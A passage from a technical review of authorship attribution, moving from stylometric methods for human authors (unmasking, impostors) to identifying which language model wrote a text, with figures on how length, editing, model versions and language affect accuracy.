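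Topic can also inflate published accuracies. In tests with 20 bloggers, Koppel and colleagues got 63.2% at best from function words alone and 86.1% from content words combined with three-character sequences. Some of that gain could come from what the bloggers wrote about. Zechner found that accuracy on forum and blog posts was higher when alternate posts went into the reference and test samples than when the posts were split into an earlier and a later half. This may be because neighbouring posts often share a subject. Before relying on a published accuracy, it helps to check how the study divided its texts.

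### Unmasking

Verification is harder than choosing between candidates, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a given author did not write. Koppel and colleagues showed that it doesn't work to train a classifier to distinguish the questioned book from the author's other work and conclude that the author is the same if the classifier fails. Their classifier distinguished *The House of the Seven Gables* from the work of Herman Melville, James Fenimore Cooper and Hawthorne with over 98% accuracy each time, although Hawthorne wrote it. A handful of words, including "he" and "she", accounted for the difference.

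Unmasking, which Koppel and Schler introduced in 2004, measures how deep the differences go:

1. Cut both bodies of writing into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. Calculate the frequencies of the 250 most common words in each chunk.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of chunks apart, and measure its accuracy on chunks it has not seen.
4. Remove the words that helped most, three from each side.
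5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, recording the accuracy each time.
6. Give the resulting curve to a second classifier, which has learned from other pairs what same-author and different-author curves look like.

If one person wrote both texts, only a few words distinguish them, so accuracy drops sharply after a few rounds of removing those words. Accuracy falls slowly when the texts have different authors, because many other differences remain.

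Koppel and colleagues tested unmasking on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors. Even the shortest book had at least 19,000 words, divided into 38 chunks. The method correctly classified 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs, an accuracy of 95.7%. It wrongly attributed Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to both of her sisters.

Unmasking also worked on a probable case of disguised authorship. Ben Ish Chai, a nineteenth-century rabbi in Baghdad, claimed to have found a collection of 524 legal letters in an archive, but historians believe he wrote them himself. The letters differed most from his acknowledged ones in their standard sign-offs. The method removed these differences first, and the remaining ones then shrank sharply, as they do when both sets of texts have the same author.

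Unmasking in its original form fails on short texts, which yield too few chunks. Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues adapted it to pairs of texts of about 4,000 words each in *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (2019). They filled 30 chunks of 700 words by drawing words at random from each text, reusing words when they ran out, and averaged the curves from several runs. Accuracy was 75–80%. When they left uncertain cases undecided, the method classified half of all cases, and all its same-author verdicts were correct. But it identified only about 16 of the 40 same-author pairs in the test, and with so few verdicts, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

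### The impostors method

For shorter texts, *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) compares the suspect's writing with texts by other people, known as impostors. The investigator checks whether the questioned text is closer to the suspect's writing than to any impostor's. A simple version of this method is unsafe. When Koppel and colleagues tried one on the 21 books, it recognised 19 of the 20 same-author pairs but wrongly accepted 64 of the 189 different-author pairs. If the real author is missing from the comparison and writes more like the suspect than the impostors do, the investigator will wrongly attribute the text to the suspect.

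Koppel and Winter's version makes this less likely by repeating the comparison with different features. Koppel and colleagues describe the steps for two 500-word blog posts, X and Y:

1. Find the 250 posts most similar to Y in a large collection, and choose 25 of them at random as impostors.
2. Represent each post by the frequencies of 100,000 short character sequences, most of them four characters long.
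3. Choose 40% of these features at random, and find which of the 26 posts (Y and the impostors) is most similar to X.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 100 trials, each with a new random choice of features.
5. Conclude that X and Y have the same author if Y wins at least 11 trials.

If all 26 posts were equally similar to X, Y would win about four trials in 100. An accidental resemblance usually depends on particular features and disappears when the random selection leaves those features out. Koppel and colleagues set the threshold of 11 on separate data, then tested the method on 1,000 pairs. In half of the pairs, one author had written both texts. The method classified 87.3% of the pairs correctly.

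The method's accuracy depends on the quality of the impostors. Buz reports in *Who wrote the web?* that Koppel and Winter achieved 87.4% accuracy with impostors from other blogs and 83.2% with texts from web searches. Measuring only the similarity between the two posts gave 70.6% or 74.2%, depending on the measure. Buz also warns that the method is hard to rely on when the two texts differ in topic or genre. Even with impostors from blogs, about one verdict in eight was wrong, which is too many for an accusation based on the method alone.

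### What carries over to language models

The biggest advantage of attributing text to a model rather than a human author is the supply of reference text. Scholars can't get more writing from a dead author such as Hawthorne, but an investigator can generate millions of words with any model that is still available. The old minimums of 5,000 or 10,000 reference words per candidate are then no longer an obstacle. The investigator can also request text in the same genre and on the same topic as the questioned text, which removes much of the confusion that Zechner found in function words. More reference text does not reduce the chance variation in the questioned text's word frequencies, which depends on the length of that text.

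A model can also change its style on request much more readily than most people can. Unmasking assumes that an author's texts differ in only a few common words. Ben Ish Chai's letters fitted that assumption, but a model told to write in short sentences or imitate a particular columnist may change far more than its sign-offs. A reference sample in the model's default style could then mislead. An investigator who doesn't know the instructions should generate samples under several plausible ones and check whether the attribution holds.

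Related models are harder to tell apart than related authors. Unmasking confused the Brontë sisters with one another even though each learned to write as a separate person, and two versions of Claude may share much of their training. Some models from other labs, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, also write like Claude. An investigator using the impostors method to test whether Claude wrote a text should therefore include those two models among the impostors, along with other versions of Claude if the claim is about a particular version.

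The word counts from studies of human authors don't carry over to language models. ATLAS worked on texts of 90 to 220 words, a small fraction of what Eder needed for novels. But it chose among only five model families and used a much newer method than Delta, so the comparison doesn't show that models are easier to recognise than people.

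## How accuracy grows with the length of model-written text

Modarres and colleagues note that most attribution studies summarize their results in a single score, which can't show how much text a method needs. In their own experiment, they vary the length of the text, along with the editing, the task, the similarity of the candidates and the language, so the effect of length can be compared with the effects of the other conditions.

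### Eight models and 799 prompts

The main test uses one model from each of eight families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 32B. Each model answered the same 799 prompts, most of them open-ended, and about 95% of the answers were longer than 50 words. The researchers measured four groups of features in every answer:

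- layout, which covers length, headings, lists, punctuation and repeated phrases
- grammar and vocabulary, such as the share of function words, the variety of words and the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech
- wording, meaning the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters
- content, which an embedding model converts into a list of 1,536 numbers

They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which gives each feature a weight for each model and adds up the results. They trained it on the answers to four-fifths of the prompts, about 640 per model, and tested it on the rest. Using all four groups of features on complete, unedited answers, the classifier identified the correct model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance with eight candidates.

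### From 50 words to a full answer

To test the effect of length, Modarres and colleagues took passages of exactly 50, 100, 200 and 400 words from the beginning, middle or end of an answer. They used only answers with at least 400 words, so that passages of every length came from the same answers.

The study gives figures for heavily edited text. GPT-4o mini first paraphrased each answer in full. The researchers then removed up to 15 words from each end, along with all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The classifier identified the right model about 22% of the time from 50 words at the beginning or in the middle of an answer, and about 27% of the time from the last 50 words. Accuracy rose steadily with length and reached about 50% for the full answer. The study plots the curves for unedited text without giving the figures, and says they have the same shape at higher accuracy.

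Even at 27% accuracy, the classifier named the wrong model almost three times in four. Endings were more informative than beginnings at every length below the full answer. Longer conclusions and offers of further help might explain this, but sign-offs of a few words can't, because the editing had already removed the last 15 words. If an investigator can obtain only part of a document, the end may be the most useful part.

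When the researchers included shorter answers, accuracy on fully edited text was 56%, higher than for the long answers alone. Some models write longer answers than others, so length is a clue, and it is probably less useful when every answer is long. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that short answers are easier to attribute.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length on accuracy for unedited text in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3) and fine-tuned a language model to recognise the source. They did the same for four smaller open models. To test the effect of length, they cut off the responses after a set number of tokens. A single token gave about 50% accuracy in both groups, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. Accuracy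 improved little after 256 tokens, or about 190 words.

One token can be so informative because chat systems tend to open their answers in the same ways. GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", and Claude with phrases such as "Based on the text". People who pass off a chatbot's answer as their own are likely to delete such openings. When Modarres and colleagues cut up to 15 words from each end of otherwise unedited answers, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.1%.

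Sun and colleagues also asked the four open models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words. Accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 96.3% for responses of normal length. A 100-word excerpt from a longer text may be harder to attribute, because it can lack the opening and ending that a complete answer has.

These accuracies are higher than those of Modarres and colleagues partly because Sun and colleagues had about 15 times as many reference texts per model and used a stronger method. On responses without punctuation or formatting, their fine-tuned model was right 93.8% of the time for the four open models, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression on words and word pairs.

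### What editing removes

Modarres and colleagues applied their edits in stages. The table shows the accuracy of each group of features on answers of all lengths.

| Version of the answer | Layout | Grammar and vocabulary | Wording | Content | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Ends cut, no formatting | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
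| Stripped (also no capitals or punctuation) | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| One-third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased and stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Stripping hurt the layout features most because it deletes the headings, lists and punctuation marks they count, and they lost two-thirds of their advantage over guessing. Paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by only four percentage points, because the researchers had told GPT-4o mini to keep the paragraphs, the lists and the approximate length.

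The wording features lost about 12 points from stripping, 12 from paraphrasing and 26 from both together, but they remained the strongest single group in every version. A paraphraser has to keep names, numbers and technical terms, which preserves the model's choice of examples. Stripping hardly changed the text's meaning, but the content features still lost 15 points. Modarres and colleagues conclude that embeddings also record some style and formatting.

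On full answers, paraphrasing and stripping together lowered accuracy by about 26 points. Giving the classifier a full edited answer instead of 50 words of it raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, paraphrasing reduced accuracy on the five chat systems from about 97% to 91.4%, translation into Chinese to 91.8%, and summarising to 58.1%. The summaries were also shorter, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the last drop. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on text rewritten in the same way as the test text, as Modarres and colleagues appear to have done. An investigator who doesn't know how someone edited the questioned text can't edit the reference sample the same way, and should expect lower accuracy. Both studies used a model to do the rewriting, and a human editor may remove different clues.

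### Tasks that leave the model little choice

One of the four prompt sets in the experiment by Modarres and colleagues has 40 prompts for each of five kinds of task. Trained on the other three sets, the classifier correctly attributed 95.3% of arguments and advice, 87.8% of creative writing and 84.7% of explanations. Accuracy was 39.4% for texts that combined four supplied notes and 35.9% for rewrites of a supplied passage.

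Any model that rewrites a report about a flood has to mention the same river, dates and damage, so those words add almost nothing to the log-likelihood ratio. If the source passage determined three-quarters of the words, a 400-word rewrite would provide about as much evidence as 100 words of free writing. Rewrites may also have been shorter than arguments, which would explain some of the difference.

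The effect varied widely between models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's syntheses and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only six of GPT-4.1's. The study doesn't report how many syntheses by other models the classifier assigned to Claude, so these results don't show whether a "Claude" label is reliable.

An investigator who has the prompt and the source passage can recover some of the lost accuracy. Subtracting the average of all eight models' answers, as described earlier, raised accuracy to 48.8% for rewriting and 53.1% for synthesis.

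### Closely related models

Modarres and colleagues also tested pairs of related models, using complete, unedited answers and all four groups of features. Some pairs come from the same family, and others consist of a teacher and a student, which is a smaller model distilled from the teacher. With two candidates, chance accuracy is 50%.

The last column of the table gives the estimated number of answers from the same source needed for 95% accuracy. Adding up the scores of k answers multiplies the average difference between the two models by k, but the chance variation only by √k. If z is the number of standard deviations corresponding to the accuracy for one answer, the number needed is (1.645/z)². This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that each answer adds a similar amount of independent evidence.

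| Pair | Accuracy from one answer | Answers needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 1 |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) and Small 3.2 | 94.4% | About 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 6 |
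| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5% | 9 |
| Two builds of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.7% | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.3% | 27 |

Student models were no harder to tell from their teachers than other related models were from each other. The Mistral result may reflect an obvious defect, such as repetition or odd punctuation, more than a difference in style. Layout features alone separated that pair 99% of the time, but only 73% after paraphrasing, even though the paraphraser had instructions to preserve the layout, so it may have corrected such a defect.

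The most similar models in the study were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned on maths problems. They used LoRA, which stores the changes to a model separately so that they can be applied at any strength, and compared seven strengths from 5% to 100%. Using wording alone, the classifier distinguished these versions from the original model with an average accuracy of 60% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. Between versions at neighbouring strengths, its accuracy was only 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen. By the same formula, 95% accuracy between neighbouring versions would take about 100 answers for Qwen and well over 1,000 for Llama, though the Llama estimate is unreliable because 51.5% is so close to chance.

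### Reference text in the wrong language

Attribution works at least as well in Persian and Chinese as in English. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts and had the same eight models answer in each language. Accuracy on unedited answers was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese. After paraphrasing and stripping, it was 66.5% in Persian and 67.3% in Chinese, compared with 55.9% in English.

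Accuracy was much lower when the classifier learned from one language and attributed text in another. It averaged 33.4%, ranging from 19.7% (trained on Persian, tested on English) to 39.0% (trained on English, tested on Chinese). The researchers left out the wording features for this test because those features depend on the language and its script.

More text doesn't solve the problem of reference samples in a different language. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on 928 books that five models wrote in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. With at least ten reference books per model in the same language, the best methods were close to perfect in many of the tests. When the languages differed, methods based on word and character sequences scored close to zero in most combinations. A multilingual neural network did much better, although its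 accuracy depended on the pair of languages. The easiest solution for an investigator with access to the candidate models is to generate new reference text in the same language as the text in question.

### Methods that need thousands of words

Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, varied the length of English books by ten models. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. A small model, GPT-2, reads the book and records a number for each token. In one version this is the token's rank among the words GPT-2 expected, and in the other it is GPT-2's uncertainty about what would come next.
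2. Each pair of consecutive numbers becomes a point on a grid of 50 by 50 cells.
3. TRACE compares the pattern of points with those of books by each candidate model and chooses the closest match.

Accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 tokens (7,500 words) for the uncertainty version and about 50,000 tokens (37,500 words) for the rank version. The grid has 2,500 cells, so a 1,000-token text would leave most of them empty. The uncertainty version spreads each point over neighbouring cells, which is probably why it needs less text.

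These lengths are about 40 and 200 times the 256 tokens at which accuracy levelled off in Sun and colleagues' study. They result from how TRACE represents a text, so another method would be better for a 1,000-word document. A long questioned text doesn't make up for a small reference sample. With three to five reference books per model, the best method that Shetty and colleagues tested scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false attributions. With ten or more, the best score was 0.96.

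### Lengths for detecting AI text

Some studies of whether a human or a machine wrote a text report much shorter lengths. Radvand and colleagues tested passages of 10 to 150 tokens, allowing their method to mislabel at most 1% of human texts as machine-written. For news and stories, 20 to 30 tokens usually worked almost as well as 150, while encyclopedia-style text needed 50 to 100. These figures don't apply to telling models apart, where even 300 tokens were sometimes too few in the same study.

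Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that the features that best separated human from machine text within a dataset were also among the most sensitive to text length. One length-sensitive feature is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because words start to repeat. A 100-word text will therefore seem to have a richer vocabulary than a 1,000-word text by the same model. Cutting the reference texts to the length of the questioned text avoids this error.

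### Why no single word count follows

The length at which accuracy levels off means something different in each study. For Sun and colleagues, it was where accuracy approached its maximum, with unedited text and thousands of reference responses per model. For TRACE, it was where the grid held enough points. For Modarres and colleagues, the accuracy curve stopped at about 50% because the answers ended, and longer text of the same kind might have been attributed more accurately.

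Other conditions can also matter more than length. Ko and colleagues found that ATLAS became much less accurate on new model versions and new kinds of writing. Accuracy rose with length for one of the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested without a list of candidates. Even where this happens, the longer texts may also differ in genre and source.

Averaging over these conditions would give a misleading minimum length. In the test of five tasks, overall accuracy was 68.6%, but it was much higher for arguments and much lower for rewrites. Using that average to set a minimum word count would exclude arguments that are long enough to attribute and include rewrites that are too short.

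An investigator can instead measure accuracy for the case at hand. Suppose the questioned text is a 300-word product description written from a supplier's notes. The investigator can give the same notes to every candidate model, generate a few hundred descriptions of about 300 words with each, and set some aside for testing. The share of these that the method attributes correctly is a better guide than any published word count, provided the investigator also imitates any editing the questioned text went through.

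## Choosing features that hold up on new topics, versions and languages

Even a carefully generated reference sample will differ from the questioned text. The investigator may have guessed the prompt wrongly, or the provider may have updated the model since the text was written. How much these differences reduce accuracy depends largely on which features the investigator measures.

### What to measure and what it costs

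The simplest features are counts of words and character sequences, like the wording features in the experiment by Modarres and colleagues. The researchers keep up to 10,000 counts and weight them with a scheme called TF-IDF. A common version is

weight = (1 + ln count) × (1 + ln(N / d))

where N is the number of texts and d is the number of texts that contain the term. A word that occurs three times in an answer and appears in one answer in 100 gets a weight of 11.8. The word "the", with 30 occurrences in the answer and some in every other answer, gets 4.4.

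A few hundred reference texts per candidate can be enough for these features. They identified the right model 80% of the time with about 640 answers per model. A handful of texts is too few, even if each one is long. On GhostWriteBench, the 325 books that Shetty and colleagues used to test TRACE, word and character sequences scored 0.40 out of 1 with three to five reference books per model and 0.96 with ten or more.

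To measure grammatical patterns, a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counts single labels, pairs and runs of three. Modarres and colleagues add 17 other measures, such as average word length. These features ignore most of the vocabulary, so they might seem more reliable when the topic changes, but they require a labelling program for the language of the text.

Learned representations, such as the content features in the same experiment, come from a neural network. An investigator can use an existing network unchanged, which takes no more reference text than counting words, or fine-tune it to separate the candidates, which usually takes more. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned networks in four ways on texts by five model families. With 1,000 texts per family, three of the methods reached 95–96% accuracy, but the fourth reached 49% and needed 10,000 texts per family to pass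 98%.

The remaining option is closest to the likelihood calculation described earlier. An investigator can't see the probabilities that Claude assigns to a text, but can fit an open model to a large sample of Claude's writing and use that model's probabilities instead. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training. It stores many short contexts from a source's texts, each with the token that came next. At every position in the questioned text, it finds the most similar stored contexts and adjusts the open model's prediction towards the tokens that followed them. With a separate store for each source, the method averaged 84% accuracy in closed-set attribution. A store built from one kind of writing can give misleading matches for another, so the method keeps several stores and uses the most suitable one for each text.

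### New prompts and genres

Modarres and colleagues tested how well their features work on unfamiliar prompts by leaving each of their four prompt sets out of training in turn and testing the classifier on the omitted set.

| Features | Every prompt set used in training | Tested set left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 50.7% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Wording | 80.1% | 75.5% |
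| Content | 66.0% | 61.1% |
| All four | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Wording lost nearly five points but was still far more accurate than grammar. This result goes against the usual advice for attributing human writing, which is to distrust vocabulary because it depends on the topic. One likely reason is that every model answered the same prompts. If all eight models write about glaciers, the word "glacier" can't distinguish them, and the classifier has to rely on other words. An investigator can control for topic in the same way by giving every candidate model identical prompts.

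The loss can be larger than the averages show. Two of the four prompt sets came from the same source, so leaving one out still left similar prompts in the training data. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on those two sets, and 68.6% and 67.9% on the other two. Part of that gap comes from the rewriting and synthesis tasks described earlier.

Whole books gave a similar result when reference text was plentiful. With ten or more books per model, word and character sequences scored 0.92 on genres missing from the reference books, compared with 0.82 for TRACE. With three to five books, the sequences scored 0.20, while the best version of TRACE scored 0.49. Simple counts therefore worked well on new genres only when the reference books were varied enough for the classifier to separate a model's habits from the subjects of particular books.

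### How ATLAS works

ATLAS, the method of Ko and colleagues, uses likelihoods under fitted models. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and works as follows:

1. For each model family, ATLAS adds a small set of adjustable weights to the open model and trains them to predict that family's texts. The original weights stay fixed, and the additions for all five families come to 0.33% of the model's size.
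2. Each of the five adapted models reads the questioned text and gives a probability to every token in it.
3. At each token, ATLAS divides a family's probability by that of each rival. It replaces any ratio above 1 with 1, then multiplies the ratios together. A family that gave the token the highest probability scores 1, and the others score less.
4. ATLAS repeats step 3 with the square, fourth and eighth roots of the ratios, which makes large differences count for less.
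5. It averages all the scores for each family and names the family with the highest average.

Ko and colleagues train each adaptation only to predict one family's writing, and compare families only after training. They chose this design because a classifier trained to separate sources can rely on any difference in the reference texts, including one that disappears in a new setting.

The cap in step 3 prevents a few tokens from deciding the result. Suppose that on nine of ten tokens, family A's model gives a probability 1.2 times as high as family B's, but on the tenth, B's is ten times as high as A's. The ordinary log-likelihood ratio is 9 × ln 1.2 − ln 10 = −0.66, which favours B. Under step 3, A scores 1 on nine tokens and 0.1 on the tenth, an average of 0.91. B scores 0.83 on nine tokens and 1 on the tenth, an average of 0.85, so step 3 favours A.

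The cap limits the effect of extreme ratios, which may reflect a name or phrase that happened to appear in one model's training data. If the two adapted models were the true sources rather than approximations, the cap would discard useful evidence. In tests with 10,000 texts per family, capping raised accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8% and changed accuracy on familiar versions by less than one percentage point.

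### Why new versions do more harm than new topics

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, a benchmark they built from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They gave all five models the same prompts, which included details such as a headline or a product name, and told them to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings or lists. The training set had about 30,000 news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews per family, all from one version of each model.

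The test for new domains used patent abstracts and forum questions, with a different style of instruction. The test for new versions used three later releases from each family. For example, training used Claude Opus 4.6, and the test used Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% (DA-MTL) |
| New domains | 98.0% | 95.3% (DA-MTL) |
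| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% (Idiosyncrasies) |
| New domains and versions | 74.3% | 65.3% (Idiosyncrasies) |

DA-MTL and Idiosyncrasies (the method of Sun and colleagues described earlier) are both fine-tuned neural classifiers. Ko and colleagues rebuilt both on a network the same size as the one in ATLAS, so ATLAS's advantage doesn't come from a larger model. The three methods are practically equal under familiar conditions, so an investigator who tested only those conditions would have no reason to prefer any of them.

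All ten methods in the comparison lost more accuracy on new versions than on new domains. A patent abstract by Opus 4.6 still comes from the model that supplied the reference texts, whereas Opus 5 is a different model with a related name. ATLAS lost 1.8 points on new domains, 15.4 on new versions, and 25.5 when both changed, which is more than the sum of the separate losses.

Most of the errors were texts wrongly attributed to Claude. When both domain and version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. The test had equal numbers of texts from each family, so even if ATLAS had correctly attributed every Claude text, at most 57% of its "Claude" attributions could have been right. An investigator who saw only the overall accuracy of 74% would put too much trust in a "Claude" attribution.

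Longer texts may not correct these errors. If text from a new Gemini version is, on average, more probable under the model fitted to Claude's writing than under the one fitted to an old Gemini's, adding more text will usually strengthen the wrong conclusion. Correcting the error requires reference text from the new version. Providers retire old versions, so an organisation that expects to make attributions should save samples from each release while it is available.

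### Other changes can be worse

Ko and colleagues ran the same methods on OpenTuringBench, an older benchmark of news articles by seven small open models. It includes several changes that MAABench does not. Guessing among the seven models is right 14.3% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Larger models from the same releases | 99.7% | 99.5% |
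| Models rewriting their own texts | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Essays instead of news | 95.7% | 62.2% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Models revising or continuing human text | 41.9% | 32.4% |

The essay results show that a new topic can greatly reduce some methods' accuracy. DA-MTL lost only four points on the new domains in MAABench but 38 on the essays. The training articles all belonged to one genre, while MAABench had four, and training on several genres may have taught the methods to ignore features specific to any one of them. Versions mattered more than topics in MAABench, but an investigator whose reference sample covers only one kind of writing shouldn't rely on that result.

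Replacing two of the models with larger ones from the same release did almost no harm to attribution. At least for these models, a change in size evidently matters much less than a change in generation.

The worst result, 42% accuracy among seven candidates, came from texts that mixed human and machine writing. Many of the words in such a text are the human author's, so they give little evidence of which model was involved. Asking a chatbot to polish a draft produces this kind of text, and 42% accuracy is far too low to support an accusation.

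### Can more reference text replace questioned text?

ATLAS was right 99.7% of the time on texts of at most about 220 words, while the eight-family classifier of Modarres and colleagues was right 81.4% of the time on complete answers of up to about 1,500 words. ATLAS also had about 30,000 reference texts per family, compared with about 640 for the other classifier. A large reference sample may therefore make up for a short questioned text, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

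Ko and colleagues also trained ATLAS on smaller samples, and the results don't support that explanation.

| Reference texts per family | Familiar | New domains | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 80.1% | 67.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 97.6% | 82.8% | 72.1% |
| About 30,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 84.4% | 74.3% |

With 1,000 texts per family, only about one and a half times as many as in the other experiment, ATLAS still reached 98.7%. Nearly all of the 18-point gap must come from other differences between the studies:

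- Modarres and colleagues had eight candidates instead of five.
- Their prompts were much more varied, and included rewriting tasks that leave a model little choice. MAABench asked for four kinds of writing in a fixed format.
- They sampled at a higher temperature (1.0 instead of 0.7).
- They used logistic regression on fixed features, while ATLAS adapts a large language model.

The choice of method seems to matter a great deal, because a large reference sample can't make up for features that miss most of the evidence. Sniffer, which feeds statistics from four unmodified language models to a small classifier, scored only 76.0% under familiar conditions, even with all 30,000 texts per family.

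In ATLAS, increasing the number of reference texts per family from 1,000 to 30,000 (roughly 185,000 to 5.5 million words) cut the error rate under familiar conditions from 1.35% to 0.23%. If errors shrink with length as the earlier formulas imply, making the questioned text about 50% longer, perhaps an extra 90 words, would have had the same effect.

More reference text brings the fitted models closer to the real ones, which can reduce the amount of questioned text needed, but never below the length an ideal observer would require. Measuring this trade-off properly would require varying the amounts of reference and questioned text together, which neither study did.

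The first thousand texts are the most valuable to an investigator. After that, adding new versions and genres is probably better than adding more texts of the same kind. With 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS was more accurate on new versions than any of the fine-tuned methods it was compared with were with 30,000.

### New languages

La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested attribution on short news articles in 18 languages. The candidates were human writers and seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each source had about 1,000 training texts per language. The table gives the best score any method achieved across all 18 languages, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing scores about 0.125.

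| Languages of the reference texts | Best score |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.93 |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.68 |
| Spanish | 0.56 |
| English | 0.43 |

The three-language sample was no larger than the single-language ones, so its advantage came from variety. The sample in all 18 languages was 18 times as large, so size may explain part of its advantage.

English was the least useful of the three languages to learn from, although reference text is easiest to find in English. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian works better because a method has to learn deeper patterns to handle its many word endings. Book-length tests by Greco and colleagues cast doubt on this. With at least ten reference books per model, their multilingual neural network averaged 0.89 on other languages after training on Italian but only 0.41 after training on Russian. When it was trained on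 Chinese, adding reference books lowered the average from 0.82 to 0.63, perhaps because the network learned patterns specific to Chinese.

Attribution can transfer very well between related languages. The network trained on Italian books scored 0.98 on Spanish ones. It scored only 0.68 on Italian books in unfamiliar genres, so a new genre lowered its score more than a closely related language did. TRACE failed to transfer even between Italian and Spanish, because the patterns it measures differ between the two languages regardless of which model wrote the book.

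Among the simpler features, layout and content carry over best. When Modarres and colleagues trained on one of English, Persian and Chinese and tested on another, accuracy averaged 29.7% with layout alone and 30.6% with content alone, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Grammar averaged 19.7%, probably lowered by the use of an English labelling program for all three languages. Layout is easy to remove, and its accuracy fell to 19.4% after they stripped formatting and punctuation. Subtracting the average of all eight models' answers, as described earlier, raises content accuracy to 53.0%.

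In an unfamiliar language, detectors also tend to misattribute texts to particular sources. La Cava and colleagues found that their detectors assigned too many texts to OPT, an old model from Meta, after training on English, and too many to a model called Eagle after training on Russian. As with ATLAS and Claude, a method may default to one source when its confidence is low.

### Testing a method before relying on it

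An investigator can find out how a method copes with unfamiliar text by deliberately leaving things out of its training. For an op-ed that may have gone through a paraphrasing tool, the test could go as follows:

1. Give every candidate model the same prompts for several kinds of writing, in the language of the questioned text and at about its length.
2. Leave one kind of writing out of training completely, and test on it. In every test, keep all answers to a given prompt on the same side of the split.
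3. Train on an older version of each model and test on a newer one.
4. Train on unedited text and test on text that has been through a paraphraser.
5. Test on texts that combine the new kind of writing, the new version and the editing. The losses can be larger together than their sum, as they were for ATLAS.
6. For each candidate, record how often the method was right when it gave that candidate's name.

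The accuracy in step 5 is the one to rely on, even if the method scored 99% on familiar text. An investigator can skip the test for a change that clearly doesn't apply. For example, if server records establish the exact version and it is still available, there is no need to hold out a version.

When several methods are compared, the one that scores highest on the held-out texts may have done so partly by luck, so its accuracy needs to be measured again on texts that weren't used to choose it. Testing on more texts also narrows the margin of error, which for a measured accuracy of 80% is about eight points either way with 100 texts and about four with 400.

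## Allowing for a source that is not on the list

A method can pass all of those tests and still attribute a text to the wrong model, because the investigator may never have sampled the true source. The method therefore needs a "none of these" result, and the investigator needs to know how often it returns that result when the true source is not among the candidates.

### Why a closed-set classifier always names a candidate

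Most classifiers give each candidate a score and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The usual conversion, softmax, is

probability of candidate k = exp(score of k) / Σ exp(score of j)

where the sum runs over all candidates. Scores of 2 for Claude, 0 for GPT and −1 for Gemini become 84%, 11% and 4%. Scores of −8, −10 and −11 give exactly the same percentages, although all three candidates now fit the text much worse. Only the differences between scores count, so "84% Claude" means that Claude fits better than GPT and Gemini, and it may still fit badly. As Ko and colleagues note, the standard ATLAS score has the same property.

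Longer texts make the problem worse. Suppose that r is the true source and that the list contains only p and q. The average log-likelihood ratio in favour of p is then

gain per token = KL(r, q) − KL(r, p)

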